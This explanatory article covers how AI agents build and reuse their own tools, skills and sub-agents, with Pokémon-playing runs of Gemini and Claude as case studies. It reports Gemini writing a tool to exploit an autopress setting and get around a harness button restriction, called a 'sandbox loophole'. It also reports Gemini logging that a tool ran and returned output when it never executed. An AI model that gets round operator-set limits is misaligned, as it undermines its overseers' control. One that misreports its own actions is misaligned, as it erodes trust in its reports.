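# How consistently frontier AI models use the sub-agents and tools they create

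## Sub-agents, self-made tools and what counts as using them

Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini now often work as agents, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action, sometimes for hours or days. Many of these agents can also create tools and sub-agents as they work. They write small programs, save instructions for later, and start other model sessions to do part of a job. An agent can be good at creating these tools and sub-agents but poor at using them, or the reverse.

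Suppose an agent playing a game with a large map keeps walking into walls, so it writes a short route-finding script, tests that it works and saves it as find_route. An hour later, the agent has to cross a cave. It plots the path by hand instead of running the script, gets two turns wrong and takes forty moves on a trip that needed fifteen. The agent can write and run a route finder, but "it failed to use its tool" could describe at least two different problems. The model's context may no longer have mentioned the script, or it may have mentioned the script and the model plotted the route by hand anyway.

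### How an agent makes and calls a helper

The loop starts when a program sends the model a text that contains instructions, the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with ordinary prose or with a structured request to run a tool, known as a tool call. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The sample code in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the developer guide to running several GPT-5.6 agents at once, repeats this until a reply contains no tool calls.

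The model retains nothing of the session between rounds. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The agent in the cave can therefore use the script only if something in the window refers to it or the agent searches its files.

The harness is the software around the model. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four parts that an agent can edit while it runs. The system prompt holds the standing instructions. Sub-agents are specialised modules for particular jobs, such as planning a battle. Skills are reusable routines, either written advice or runnable code. Memory is a lasting store of facts and observations. The agent edits these parts through meta-tools, a fixed set of commands such as define_agent and run_code. A self-made tool is any tool, skill or sub-agent definition that the model writes during its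 work, rather than one supplied by people.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, makes finer distinctions. It defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. A plan serves only one task, and an episodic memory records what happened. A skill records how to do something, which the survey writes as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a function that returns 1 if the skill fits the current observation and goal, and 0 if it doesn't. π is the procedure, T determines when the procedure has finished, and R is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, inputs and outputs. In commercial coding agents, C is usually just a one-sentence description, from which the model has to judge whether the skill applies.

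A sub-agent is a separate model call or session with its own instructions and context, and the main agent that starts it is the orchestrator. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a person or the model itself defines a sub-agent by writing a short text file. The file needs only two fields, a name and a description of when to delegate, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Its body becomes the sub-agent's system prompt, and optional fields restrict the sub-agent's tools or assign it a cheaper model. The orchestrator calls the sub-agent with a message describing the task. The sub-agent normally starts with that message, its own prompt and the project's standing notes, but not the conversation so far or the files the orchestrator has already read. It then returns a report to the orchestrator. In Google's equivalent, a sub-agent may make dozens of tool calls and test runs and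 return a single response, as Wotherspoon and Patel (2026) explain in *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI*.

Skills take up less context when they load. In the format that Anthropic introduced in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. At the start of a session, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the system prompt. If a skill seems relevant, the model opens the full file, and may then read other files or run a script without reading it. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available with only a line or two about each in its prompt, but whether it opens the right one depends on how well those lines match the situation.

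### The stages at which use can fail

An agent has to go through six steps to get from a recurring problem to benefiting from a tool it made, and the agent in the cave could have failed at any of them.

| Stage | A failure in the route-finding example |
|---|---|
| Seeing the need | The agent walks into walls all day and never considers a script |
| Creating the item | It writes a script that overlooks one-way ledges |
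| Remembering that it exists | It saves a good script and loses track of it |
| Calling it at the right moment | It has the script in view and plots a long route by hand, or runs the script for a two-step walk |
| Calling it correctly | It enters the coordinates in the wrong order |
| Acting on the result | It gets a valid path and walks a different one |

Underuse means not calling an available tool or sub-agent where the call would have improved the result. An agent underuses its script if it loses track of it, or if it plots the long route by hand with the script in view. If the agent never wrote a script, it underused the meta-tool it could have written one with, rather than the script itself. Misuse means calling something wrongly, or calling it where it makes the result worse or uses more resources than necessary. Examples include swapping the coordinates, calling the script for the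 two-step walk, and ignoring a valid path the script returned, which wastes the call. If the agent has learned that its script sends it over one-way ledges, it is sensible not to use the script, and the fault is in how the agent wrote it.

A log shows some of these stages better than others. Writing a script, calling it and getting an error all leave traces. An agent that doesn't call a script may have lost track of it or decided against it, and its written reasoning may not show which. For skills, Karten and colleagues count how many the agent wrote, how many it invoked at all, how many it invoked repeatedly and how many ever succeeded, all of which a log can show. For memory, their harness narrows the question by printing the title of every stored entry in every prompt, so an agent that never opens an entry has at least had its title in the context window.

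The reuse rate calculated from counts like these can mean either the share of saved items that the agent ever calls again or the share of its actions that come from saved items. An agent that saves a hundred scripts and then runs only one of them all day has a reuse rate of 1% by the first measure and perhaps 90% by the second.

Sometimes a model doesn't use a sub-agent it created because the harness hasn't loaded it. Claude Code detects new sub-agent definitions within seconds, but only in folders that existed when the session began. A model that writes its first sub-agent into a new folder can't call it until someone restarts the program. In the log, this looks the same as the model forgetting the sub-agent.

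The six steps leave out upkeep because it comes after them. Jiang and colleagues follow a skill through a longer life cycle, from the discovery of a recurring task through storage, retrieval and execution to evaluation and update, when the skill must be repaired or retired. A route finder that worked on the old map may give wrong routes on the new one, and an agent that keeps trusting it is then misusing it, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

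### Once, on request, or whenever useful

People who write about agents tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. A single log is enough to show that a model did something once. Showing that it can do it when prompted requires asking it to, preferably several times, for example by telling the agent to cross the cave with find_route and checking whether it succeeds. Showing that it does it whenever useful requires a count over many occasions, including those when the agent didn't do it, which are easy to miss because there is no action to notice.

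Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, harness design or light training. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well the model performs as run and how well it performs when well elicited. Reliability is how often a system succeeds across repeated attempts and varied conditions. An agent that uses the script to cross the cave perfectly when asked, but doesn't use it when left to itself, has a large elicitation gap. Distinguishing this from a lack of ability requires separate tests.

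Claude Code has three ways to start a sub-agent, which give the user increasing control over when it runs. By default, the model decides when to delegate based on the sub-agents' descriptions. If the user names a sub-agent in the request, Claude will typically delegate to it but may decline. If the user types @ and picks the sub-agent from a list, it is guaranteed to run. Even then, the model writes the task message, so it may still brief the sub-agent badly.

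Vendors make the strongest claims about delegation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that Claude delegates to a custom sub-agent "automatically whenever a task matches its description". The company's manual is more cautious. It gives explicit methods for cases where automatic delegation isn't enough, and it recommends putting "use proactively" in the description. The 2025 version also suggested "MUST BE USED", which suggests that Claude did not always delegate when it should have. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) similarly credits the model with a strong sense of when to start sub-agents and how many, but the same passage advises developers to instruct the model on when to do it. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the company gives no count of good and bad decisions to support it.

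Instructions can also make it impossible to observe the model's own judgement about when to delegate. *Subagents*, part of the GPT-5.5-era manual for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, restricts delegation to cases where the user explicitly asks for it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI supplies two sample instructions, one that forbids sub-agents unless the user requests them and one that encourages them wherever parallel work would help. Under the restrictive instruction, a session without delegation shows that the model obeyed, not that it judged sub-agents unnecessary. Anyone measuring underuse therefore has to check the instructions before attributing it to the model.

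### Why leaving a helper alone is sometimes right

A run with several sub-agents uses more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that vendors bill for, than a comparable run with one agent, because each sub-agent does its own reading and makes its own tool calls. Delegation can also take longer, because a sub-agent starts fresh and has to find information the orchestrator already has. Context gets lost in both directions. Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents skip the project's instruction file, so a rule such as "ignore the vendor folder" reaches them only if the task message repeats it. When a sub-agent reports back, anything its summary omits doesn't reach the orchestrator's context window.

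The main reason to delegate, however, is to keep the orchestrator's context window clean. OpenAI distinguishes context pollution, where noisy output buries useful information, from context rot, where performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. In a hypothetical case, a test run prints 50,000 tokens of log when the orchestrator has twenty steps left. If the log stays in its window, the model processes those tokens again at every step, a million in all, though caching makes the repeats cheaper. A sub-agent could read the log once and return three sentences. Delegation makes less sense for a one-line correction to a file that the orchestrator has just read. The orchestrator could make the change in one call, while a sub-agent would need an explanation and would have to open the file again, make the change and report back.

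OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the previous one, when the task is small, or when several agents would compete to change the same resource. Anthropic recommends keeping quick, targeted changes and work that needs a lot of back-and-forth in the main conversation. Wotherspoon and Patel warn that agents editing code at the same time can overwrite one another's changes.

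Nesting sub-agents multiplies the cost of a request. If every agent starts three sub-agents, three levels of nesting produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents from one request. OpenAI sets the default depth in Codex to one level and warns in its configuration guide, also titled *Subagents*, that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out.

Self-made tools involve a similar trade-off. Writing and testing a script takes effort, and afterwards its description takes up a little of every prompt. If the agent never meets another maze, it hasn't underused its route finder, though writing it may have been a poor use of effort. So a low reuse rate alone doesn't establish underuse. There must also be occasions when the saved tool would have helped but the agent didn't use it.

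### From Voyager to standard equipment

Agents that build up their own tools date back at least to Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft. According to Jiang and colleagues, a curriculum proposed increasingly hard tasks. When the agent succeeded at a new one, the system checked the solution in the game and stored it in a library as a JavaScript function with a plain-language description. For each new task, the software searched the library for descriptions with a similar meaning, so the model didn't have to remember what it had written. Around the same time, CREATOR had a model write code functions on demand as new tools, and Eureka had one write the reward functions used to train robots.

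The products of 2025 and 2026 leave more of this to the model. Anthropic released Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and made the format an open standard on 18 December, saying it hoped agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Willison (2025), a programmer who logs such releases, listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the standard's supporters, and OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation by 20 December. Sub-agents in Codex became generally available on 16 March 2026, when Willison (2026) judged that the pattern was widely supported among coding agents. Google's Gemini CLI added them in April. Claude Code has since allowed sub-agents to start other sub-agents, down to five levels. By August, OpenAI was describing multi-agent work as part of how it had trained GPT-5.6, whereas before it had been a feature of the software around the model.

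In most of these products, people still write many of the skills and sub-agent definitions, or at least ask for them. The meta-harness described by Karten and colleagues gives the model less help. It provides the meta-tools, and the model has to build its own sub-agents, skills and memory entries while playing a game. The later runs of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which Google's Gemini models play full Pokémon games, worked this way.

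## Gemini Plays Pokémon: a model that built its own helpers

In 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no affiliation to Google, connected Gemini to a Game Boy emulator and streamed it playing whole Pokémon games. The player explores towns and caves, fights battles using a team of creatures, solves puzzles and collects badges from gym leaders. The final challenge is to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, five opponents in a row. A run can take Gemini well over 100,000 turns, so it has many chances to reuse a tool or lose track of one.

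### From hand-written specialists to meta-tools

For Pokémon Blue, which Gemini first finished in May 2025, Zhang wrote the specialists himself. His project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes three, each a separate Gemini call. Pathfinder planned routes through difficult places such as mazes of spinning floor tiles. It simulated a search algorithm in its written reasoning, without running code. One example is breadth-first search, which checks squares in order of their distance from the start until it reaches the goal. The Boulder Puzzle Strategist worked out how to push the boulders in Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four. Gemini could occasionally solve those puzzles alone, and Zhang added the specialist to make it more reliable. The main model chose when to call these two. The third specialist, Guidance Gemini, ran automatically every 25 turns and criticised the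 last 100 actions.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* noted at the time that Zhang was still adjusting the harness during the first Blue run. He said he gave no walkthroughs and told Gemini only one location-specific fact, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He then restarted the game with fixed prompts and tools, and promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck.

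For the next game, Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, he replaced the specialists with meta-tools and a notepad, so Gemini had to build any pathfinder it used. It beat the Elite Four on hard mode in August 2025. Karten and colleagues, who include Zhang, date its completion of a third game, Pokémon Crystal, to November. People still watched the stream and rewrote the system prompt and the ready-made functions, so Gemini built its own helpers but not its whole harness.

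Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* identifies the version in the first run as 2.5 Pro Experimental, and Zhang used a newer preview for the second. Karten and colleagues don't name the model that played Yellow Legacy, but it was very probably also 2.5 Pro, since Google had not yet released Gemini 3 Pro in August.

In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, from December 2025, Zhang described a race between the two models that he had started about two weeks earlier. Gemini 3 Pro won in 17 days, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the post, *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. The paper and the summary both describe an unbeaten run that ended with a strategy called Operation Zombie Phoenix, so they are almost certainly about the same run by 3 Pro, even though a race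 that long probably finished in early December.

Zhang has since removed more of the support. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) reports, from notes on the stream, that by about March 2026 Gemini had beaten Blue again, this time without the minimap, the two puzzle specialists or the precomputed data on which tiles it could walk on. Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its way.

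### What Gemini built without being asked

Karten and colleagues describe several of Gemini's inventions as unprompted. The harness included commands for making tools, so they presumably mean that nobody asked Gemini for these particular inventions.

One was press_sequence, a tool that 3 Pro wrote in Crystal. The harness did not let the model enter complex runs of button presses, which it needed to rename a Pokémon. But the harness's autopress_buttons setting allowed self-made tools to press buttons, so Gemini wrote one that took any list of buttons and pressed them all. Karten and colleagues call this workaround a sandbox loophole. A tool like this can save far more work than it takes to write, because almost everything in the game involves pressing buttons.

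Another was a truth table for the switch puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground, where switches open and close a set of shutters. A truth table lists every combination of settings with its result, so three on-off switches would need 2³ = 8 rows. Gemini wrote its table in the notepad so it could look results up instead of working them out again. It was still stuck on the puzzle for days because, after a battle, it had skipped a conversation containing a hint that it needed and could not get from its records.

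The model may also have learned the puzzle's solution in training. In the system prompt, Zhang told it to rely on what it observed in the game and not on its training data. Readers quoted his explanation in alphabetting's *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a Hacker News thread about the post. When he gave the model the puzzle outside the game, it solved it "significantly more often than not". Several commenters doubted that a prompt can make a model ignore what it has learned. Even so, Zhang's test is a small example of an elicitation gap.

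The longest-running helper Gemini built was the battle_strategist_agent, the sub-agent that chose moves in Yellow Legacy. Karten and colleagues extracted 14 versions of its instructions from around the Elite Four, between turns 138,119 and 160,511, and drew each one as a decision graph. The first was a long chain of survival checks, any of which could veto a move. Four more versions followed between turns 138,914 and 138,925, as Gemini added a veto, pruned the graph, merged the vetoes and cut back to a minimal fallback. At turn 139,085, it rebuilt the full instructions in compact form.

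The instructions then grew again. Gemini added checks on the current opponent and on remaining health, and by turn 151,441 the sub-agent was reading the on-screen text and predicting the opponent's actions. At turn 156,631 Gemini replaced it with a "master" agent that passed each decision to five named sub-checks, much as a programmer splits a function that has become too long into smaller ones. Gemini revised the master agent twice more.

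Meanwhile it kept losing. These are the lifetime attempts that Karten and colleagues report.

| Opponent | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lorelei | 18 | Got past her at least 15 times |
| Bruno | 20 | Got past him at least 12 times |
| Agatha | 18 | Got past her at least 12 times |
| Lance | 19 | Got past him 4 times |
| Champion | 4 | Won on the fourth attempt |

The totals can't all be right if every attempt started with Lorelei, because Gemini could not have faced Bruno more often than it faced her. They still show that Lance was the main obstacle.

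The rewrites may be why Gemini won the battle, but the published figures don't show which version was used in each attempt, and nobody tested an unrevised strategist for comparison. Gemini was also adding to its written memory during the same period, and repeated attempts gave it more chances to win by luck. The checkpoints do show that Gemini could find a sub-agent it had made, diagnose a fault in it and rewrite it, and that it kept doing so for more than 22,000 turns. It did something similar in Crystal, where Karten and colleagues found ten versions of a battle_advisor between turns 30,242 and 36,217.

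Over the whole Yellow Legacy run, a handful of navigation and battle components received most of the updates. This may be sensible, since an agent playing Pokémon mostly navigates and battles. It could also mean that the other components were forgotten. Update counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

### The Power Plant loop

On 29 August 2025, roughly 11,000 turns after the last of those strategist rewrites, Gemini chose to travel to the Power Plant. It opened the menu to use Fly, a move that carries the player to a previously visited town. But it kept overshooting the Pokémon it wanted in the party menu, so it decided to automate the selection.

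Gemini deleted an existing tool, get_next_pokemon_press, to make room for a new one it wrote, fly_menu_navigator. It switched on autopress_buttons, the setting that press_sequence later exploited. It then apparently tried to use the tool it had just deleted, because it added a note to its memory rebuking itself for that and for "a failure to immediately use a newly defined tool". In the same note, it told itself to use fly_menu_navigator as intended and to trust its output.

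Gemini then made a formatting mistake. Its replies had one field for the tools to run (tools_to_call) and another for the buttons to press (buttons_to_press). To run a tool with the automatic setting, Gemini had to put the word "tool" in the button field. The harness would then run the tool and press whatever buttons it returned. Gemini filled in the tool field correctly, with the text on the screen and "Power Plant" as the destination. But it put "Down" in the button field because it had worked out that it needed to scroll down the list of towns.

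Because the word "tool" was missing, the harness ignored the tool request, pressed Down, and gave control back to Gemini. Gemini then recorded in its reasoning that fly_menu_navigator had run and had returned "Down" as the best move. It sent the identical request 842 times during a stall of 1,003 turns, which lasted about three and a half hours.

This could easily persist because a working navigator would quite likely have pressed Down too, so what appeared on the screen looked like success. The software was partly to blame, since the harness didn't return an error. A one-line message that it had skipped the tool might have ended the episode on the second turn. But Gemini had built the tool to help it fly to the Power Plant, which is not a Fly destination in these games, so the Power Plant would not have appeared in the list however long Gemini scrolled.

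Around turn 172,115, Gemini completed a "mandatory self-assessment", a checklist with an item on untested assumptions and confirmation bias. It wrote that it was mindful of confirmation bias. It also correctly identified an assumption to test, that the Power Plant was a Fly destination, and planned to test it by going through the menu. It then took another step with the same broken call, without questioning whether the tool worked, which was the assumption it most needed to check.

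About 200 turns later, Gemini noticed that the cursor was back on Lavender Town, where it had started. Gemini concluded that it had gone through every destination, then closed the menu and walked to Route 10. The region has only about a dozen towns, so if each press moved the cursor, the cursor must have passed Lavender Town dozens of times before Gemini drew that conclusion. Karten and colleagues don't explain the delay.

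In terms of the six stages of use, Gemini saw a need but was mistaken about what it was. It created a tool, but this episode doesn't show whether the tool worked, because none of the 842 requests ran it. After the initial slip with the deleted tool, Gemini remembered the new one easily. If anything, Gemini stuck to it too firmly because of the note in its memory. The clear failure was at the fifth stage, calling the tool correctly. The sixth stage, acting on the result, then went wrong in an unusual way, because Gemini acted on a result it had supplied itself.

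Counting requests in the model's output would therefore overstate reuse. The count would show 842 uses of fly_menu_navigator, a tool the model made itself, and rank it among the most successful tools of the run, even though the tool was never executed.

Karten and colleagues also found that Gemini made most of its tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting a new obstacle. Once it had been stuck for more than 500 turns, it stopped making tools and kept repeating what it was already doing. They don't report how many stalls these figures are based on, so the thresholds are best read as rough. If the pattern is real, it is unfortunate, because an agent stuck for 500 turns needs a new approach more than one stuck for 50.

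They attribute this to the limits of the agent's context, and the Blue run provides some support. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's report on Gemini 2.5, which found that once the context was well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. A long stall fills the context with examples of the same action, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. However, the note that Gemini should trust its tool could have had the same effect, and no one has rerun the episode without it.

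### Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro in the same harness

The Crystal race is the closest the project came to a controlled experiment, because both models played the same game with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as 2.5 Pro and used about 60% fewer tokens. By the time Gemini 3 Pro had collected all 16 badges and beaten Red, the hidden final opponent, without losing a battle, 2.5 Pro had four badges.

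The models diverged most at Olivine Lighthouse, a tower where the player has to fall through the right pit in the floor to progress. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after it ran out of safer ideas, it stepped into one and cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to the same bad assumptions and had taken 16,403 turns by the time it obtained the Fog Badge.

Quantum Zeitgeist reports that 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens over the whole game and projects 15 billion or more for 2.5 Pro, an eightfold difference. The projection extrapolates from 2.5 Pro's progress through four of the game's sixteen badges, so a single long stall like the one at the lighthouse could inflate it greatly. The measured difference up to the milestones both models reached was about two and a half times. Elapsed time is also a poor guide, because Google's servers for 3 Pro were often overloaded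 and the run spent long periods waiting.

3 Pro still frequently called tools with the wrong parameters. These calls achieved nothing and are described in the summary as "dry runs", similar to what happened at the Power Plant. But 3 Pro generally noticed that a call had failed and corrected it, while 2.5 Pro often didn't. In the eighth gym, for example, 3 Pro was stuck in a loop because the data from the game's memory didn't show which boulders had already fallen. It looked at the screenshot, saw that they had fallen, and moved on.

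So the improvement appears to be more in recovering from incorrect calls than in making correct ones. That could matter more over a long run. A wrong call that the agent never notices can waste an afternoon, but if the agent corrects it at once, it loses well under a minute at 12 or 13 seconds a turn, as in the Power Plant loop.

Gemini 3 Pro did not always recover quickly. It wasted hours assuming that left and right controlled the in-game radio, when up and down did. It would also recognise that it should rearrange its team, but put off doing so until a battle had already begun.

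These results come from one run per model. A commenter in alphabetting's thread pointed out that much of the difference could be chance, and that it would take several runs of each model to tell. More runs would be expensive. Another commenter calculated that 1.88 billion tokens would cost $22,560 at the output price, although input is cheaper and probably made up most of the total. Others suspected that Google had trained 3 Pro on the many online accounts of where 2.5 Pro got stuck. The results don't rule that out, but such training would better explain why 3 Pro knew about a pit in a lighthouse than why it noticed a failed tool call.

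### Notes in Claude Plays Pokémon

Claude Plays Pokémon, run by David Hershey of Anthropic, started before the Gemini project and gave the model less help. Claude played Pokémon Red, and the most important aid it made for itself was a collection of notes, which was its only record of play that was no longer in its context window.

In early 2025, regular viewers saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet write notes diligently but seldom read them. Whether it would read them seemed so random that people in the chat used to speculate about it. Claude Opus 4.5, at the end of the year, was much better. It routinely consulted its notes and could usually repeat a route through an area once it had found it and written it down. Two months later, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* revisited these impressions and found that they largely held up.

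In the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind the item it needed to obtain Strength, the move for pushing boulders. Much later, it realised that it couldn't get through Victory Road without Strength. It went back, followed its stored notes and quickly reached the right place. According to the follow-up, a chain of dependencies like this would have stopped many earlier models entirely.

Reading notes consistently helps only if the notes are right, because wrong notes can mislead the agent that reads them. In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, switches open some barriers and close others, and Opus 4.5 could not work out which switches controlled which barriers. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes it constantly making mistakes and writing them down, in a search that took 112,000 steps.

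Opus 4.6 also had trouble keeping good notes. According to a commenter on the same post, it recorded what the floor switches in Victory Road looked like and used the note in later puzzles, but then deleted it while tidying its memory. Opus 4.6 never finished the game. Its successor, Opus 4.7, finished it in May 2026, and viewers reported that its notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough for it to solve the same puzzles several times.

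Hershey had given Opus 4.7 two new tools. One stored screenshots for later, and when Claude mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop, it checked a saved picture and reconsidered. The other let Claude zoom in on part of the screen, presumably because earlier models had failed to make out the Victory Road switches. Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming, and one viewer thought it had hardly used the tool at the critical points. Claude was right to leave the tool alone, even though it would look neglected in a log.

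The comparison between Claude models is less controlled than the Crystal race, because the harness changed along with the model. Earlier versions of the harness had a second Claude that criticised the first, hints about the graphics, and limits on memory files and button presses. Hershey had removed all of these by Opus 4.7. Better vision also accounts for a large part of the later progress, and nobody has run the older models in the newer harness. Viewers didn't count how many notes each model wrote or how many it reopened, so their account of the improvement is an impression, though one formed over hundreds of hours of watching. Karten and colleagues later made such counts for Gemini, in runs where an automated Refiner took over the repairs that people had been making.

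## Continual Harness: counting which self-made skills get used again

Karten and colleagues built Continual Harness to run without human repairs. It logs each time a model writes, changes or calls a skill, sub-agent or memory entry, so they could count how often these were reused.

### The agent and the Refiner

At each step of a run, the agent receives a screenshot and a small text map of its surroundings, with dots for walkable tiles and # for walls, and it can press eight buttons. It starts with a generic system prompt, a few basic skills such as press_buttons, no sub-agents and an empty memory. It can use the meta-tools to add to all of these while it plays.

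Karten and colleagues write the harness at step t as H_t = (p, G, K, M), for the prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory. After a warm-up period, a second model role called the Refiner steps in every F steps. It reads the last F steps of play and looks for navigation loops, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. Then it makes four passes over the harness:

1. It rewrites the system prompt in light of the failures it found.
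2. It creates sub-agents for multi-step patterns that keep recurring, edits those that have failed and deletes those that haven't been productive.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs code that raised errors.
4. It adds missing memory entries, corrects outdated ones and lowers the priority of entries about places the agent has left behind.

Together, these edits (Δ) produce the new harness, H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ Δ. They replace the whole prompt but add, change or delete individual entries in the other three parts. The game continues from the same position, and the agent uses the new harness from its next step.

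The agent and the Refiner are the same Gemini model with different instructions. Both can edit the harness, so either may have written a given skill in the library. This slightly changes what it means to forget a skill, because the agent never knew about a skill the Refiner wrote and has to notice it as a new item in its list.

Some other methods for improving prompts, such as GEPA, play a complete episode, revise the prompt and start again. The Refiner never goes back to the start, so it can work on problems that appear only late in a long game. But it can't replay a stretch of the game with and without an edit, so it has to judge whether the edit helped from what happens next.

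### What the harness was worth to three models

Karten and colleagues tested Continual Harness on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, with at least three runs per condition. They compared it with a minimal harness, which had only the screenshot, text map and buttons, and a hand-built expert harness, which had a route finder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Continual Harness ran in three versions. One started from scratch. The other two inherited the skills, sub-agents and memory of an earlier successful run, and the Refiner stayed on in only one of them.

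The Continual Harness paper measures efficiency in button presses. If the agent sends A, A and Down in a single tool call, that counts as three presses, so it can't look efficient just by batching its moves. The paper reports that, in both games, Continual Harness reached every monitored milestone with far fewer presses than the minimal harness and closed more than half the gap to the expert harness. Most of the remaining gap was in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles.

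Continual Harness also compares cost with progress over 24-hour runs on Emerald. It measures progress as the share of 31 milestones reached, the last of which is the third gym badge.

| Gemini model | Harness | Milestones reached | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Minimal | 98% | $215 |
| Pro | Continual Harness, from scratch | 100% | $130 |
| Pro | Continual Harness, inherited | 96–100% | $110–140 |
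| Flash | Minimal | 77% | $30 |
| Flash | Continual Harness, inherited and still refining | 80% | $42 |
| Flash-Lite | Minimal | 20% | $11 |
| Flash-Lite | Continual Harness, any version | 3–13% | Similar or higher |

Pro, the strongest model, could nearly finish the course without any help, so the harness had little room to improve its progress. The clear benefit was that it cut Pro's cost by about 40%. Flash gained three percentage points for 40% more money, but that gain could easily be noise with so few runs, and Flash's results with the other two versions varied more.

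A Princeton senior thesis from the same project, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), describes a similar system called AutoEvolve. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-built harnesses matched or beat the expert harness for roughly the first 80% of the course. An inherited harness sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but runs that couldn't revise it did worse as the game got harder.

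Flash-Lite did worse with the richer harness than without it, reaching between one and four of the 31 milestones instead of about six. Karten and colleagues call this a capability floor, and say that the gains require a model that can use the harness components properly. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. The Refiner was also Flash-Lite, so it may have misdiagnosed the agent's problems and written bad advice into the system prompt, which the agent then followed. Maintaining a harness also takes time, which leaves less of a 24-hour run for playing.

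These explanations are hard to separate because both roles always used the same model. Running Flash-Lite as the agent and Pro as the Refiner would show whether the weaker model can benefit from tools it couldn't have written. Weaker models may sometimes benefit. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 out of 100 on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. However, this is a vendor's account of its own product, and 3.7 Flash is a newer model than the Flash-Lite in these tests. GPT-5.6 had won every level of the same set, so its manuals may have come close to giving the answers.

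When Karten and colleagues trained open Gemma-4 models on this harness, the two smallest still produced no correctly formatted tool calls on Emerald.

### Most saved skills were never called

Karten and colleagues found that most skills were never called. A small working set received most of the calls, and even fewer skills ever succeeded. They call this pattern, which covers both games, the create-and-forget funnel. In their written account, they say "most" without giving a percentage.

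The agent relied heavily on the skills in the working set, many of which were route finders. Over a 24-hour run, each version of Continual Harness called navigation skills hundreds of times. Karten and colleagues measured how much longer the agent's route between fixed points was than the shortest possible path, excluding button presses spent on dialogue and battles. In runs from scratch with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the excess fell early in the run from nearly half the shortest path's length to under 10%, and it stayed there. These results cover only the best tenth of the navigation skills, so they are weak evidence about a typical one.

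Still, Gemini wrote route finders, called them repeatedly and had them repaired when they broke. This is close to the opposite of the agent that plots a path through a cave by hand and leaves its script unused. Karten and colleagues credit the skill library with most of the improvement over the minimal harness. They list no run with skills switched off, so this is an inference from the logs.

The repair process may be one reason so many skills go unused. The Refiner repairs code that has raised an error, which can only happen once the agent has run it. Frequently used skills therefore improve, while neglected ones keep their original bugs. A neglected skill is then more likely to fail when the agent tries it, which gives the agent a reason to return to the skills it already uses.

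Deletion may matter too. In describing the Refiner's four passes, Karten and colleagues mention deleting unproductive sub-agents, but only writing and repairing skills. The logs do record some skill deletions, but unused skills will still accumulate if they are easy to add and there is little reason to delete them.

### Notes the agent rarely opened

Memory followed a similar pattern, even though the agent could always see every entry's title. Karten and colleagues counted an entry as used if the agent opened it, invoked it as a skill or cited its ID in its reasoning. They focused on the first real bottleneck in each game, Mauville Gym in Emerald and Mt Moon in Red, where notes should have been most useful.

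Agents that started from scratch wrote many entries and rarely went back to them. Agents that inherited a memory consulted it actively at the two bottlenecks examined closely, but most entries still went unused. That close examination covers only one representative run per condition, so the difference between the groups needs more evidence.

The measure probably misses some use of notes. Suppose a note has the title "North exit of Mt Moon is blocked, use the east ladder". The agent can follow that advice without opening the note or citing its number, and the log will show the note as unused. Skills don't have this problem, since reading a skill's name doesn't run its code.

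It also makes sense that inherited memory would get more use, because a second agent has the notes but didn't learn the information itself. In a first run, the agent writes down what it has just learned, so the information is often still in its context window and it doesn't need the notes yet. This is a guess, but it suggests that if an agent rarely consults its notes in a first run, that isn't strong evidence of forgetting.

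### When agents dropped the sub-agents they inherited

Nearly all sub-agents called for navigation, dialogue and menu tasks handed control back cleanly, and the main agent then usually resumed what it had been doing or reached a milestone within ten steps. These measures don't show whether the sub-agents did their jobs well, or how often the main agent failed to delegate when it should have. Sub-agents used about a tenth as many tokens as the main agent. Karten and colleagues interpret this as lower token use per step, but the total would also be lower if sub-agents ran for fewer steps.

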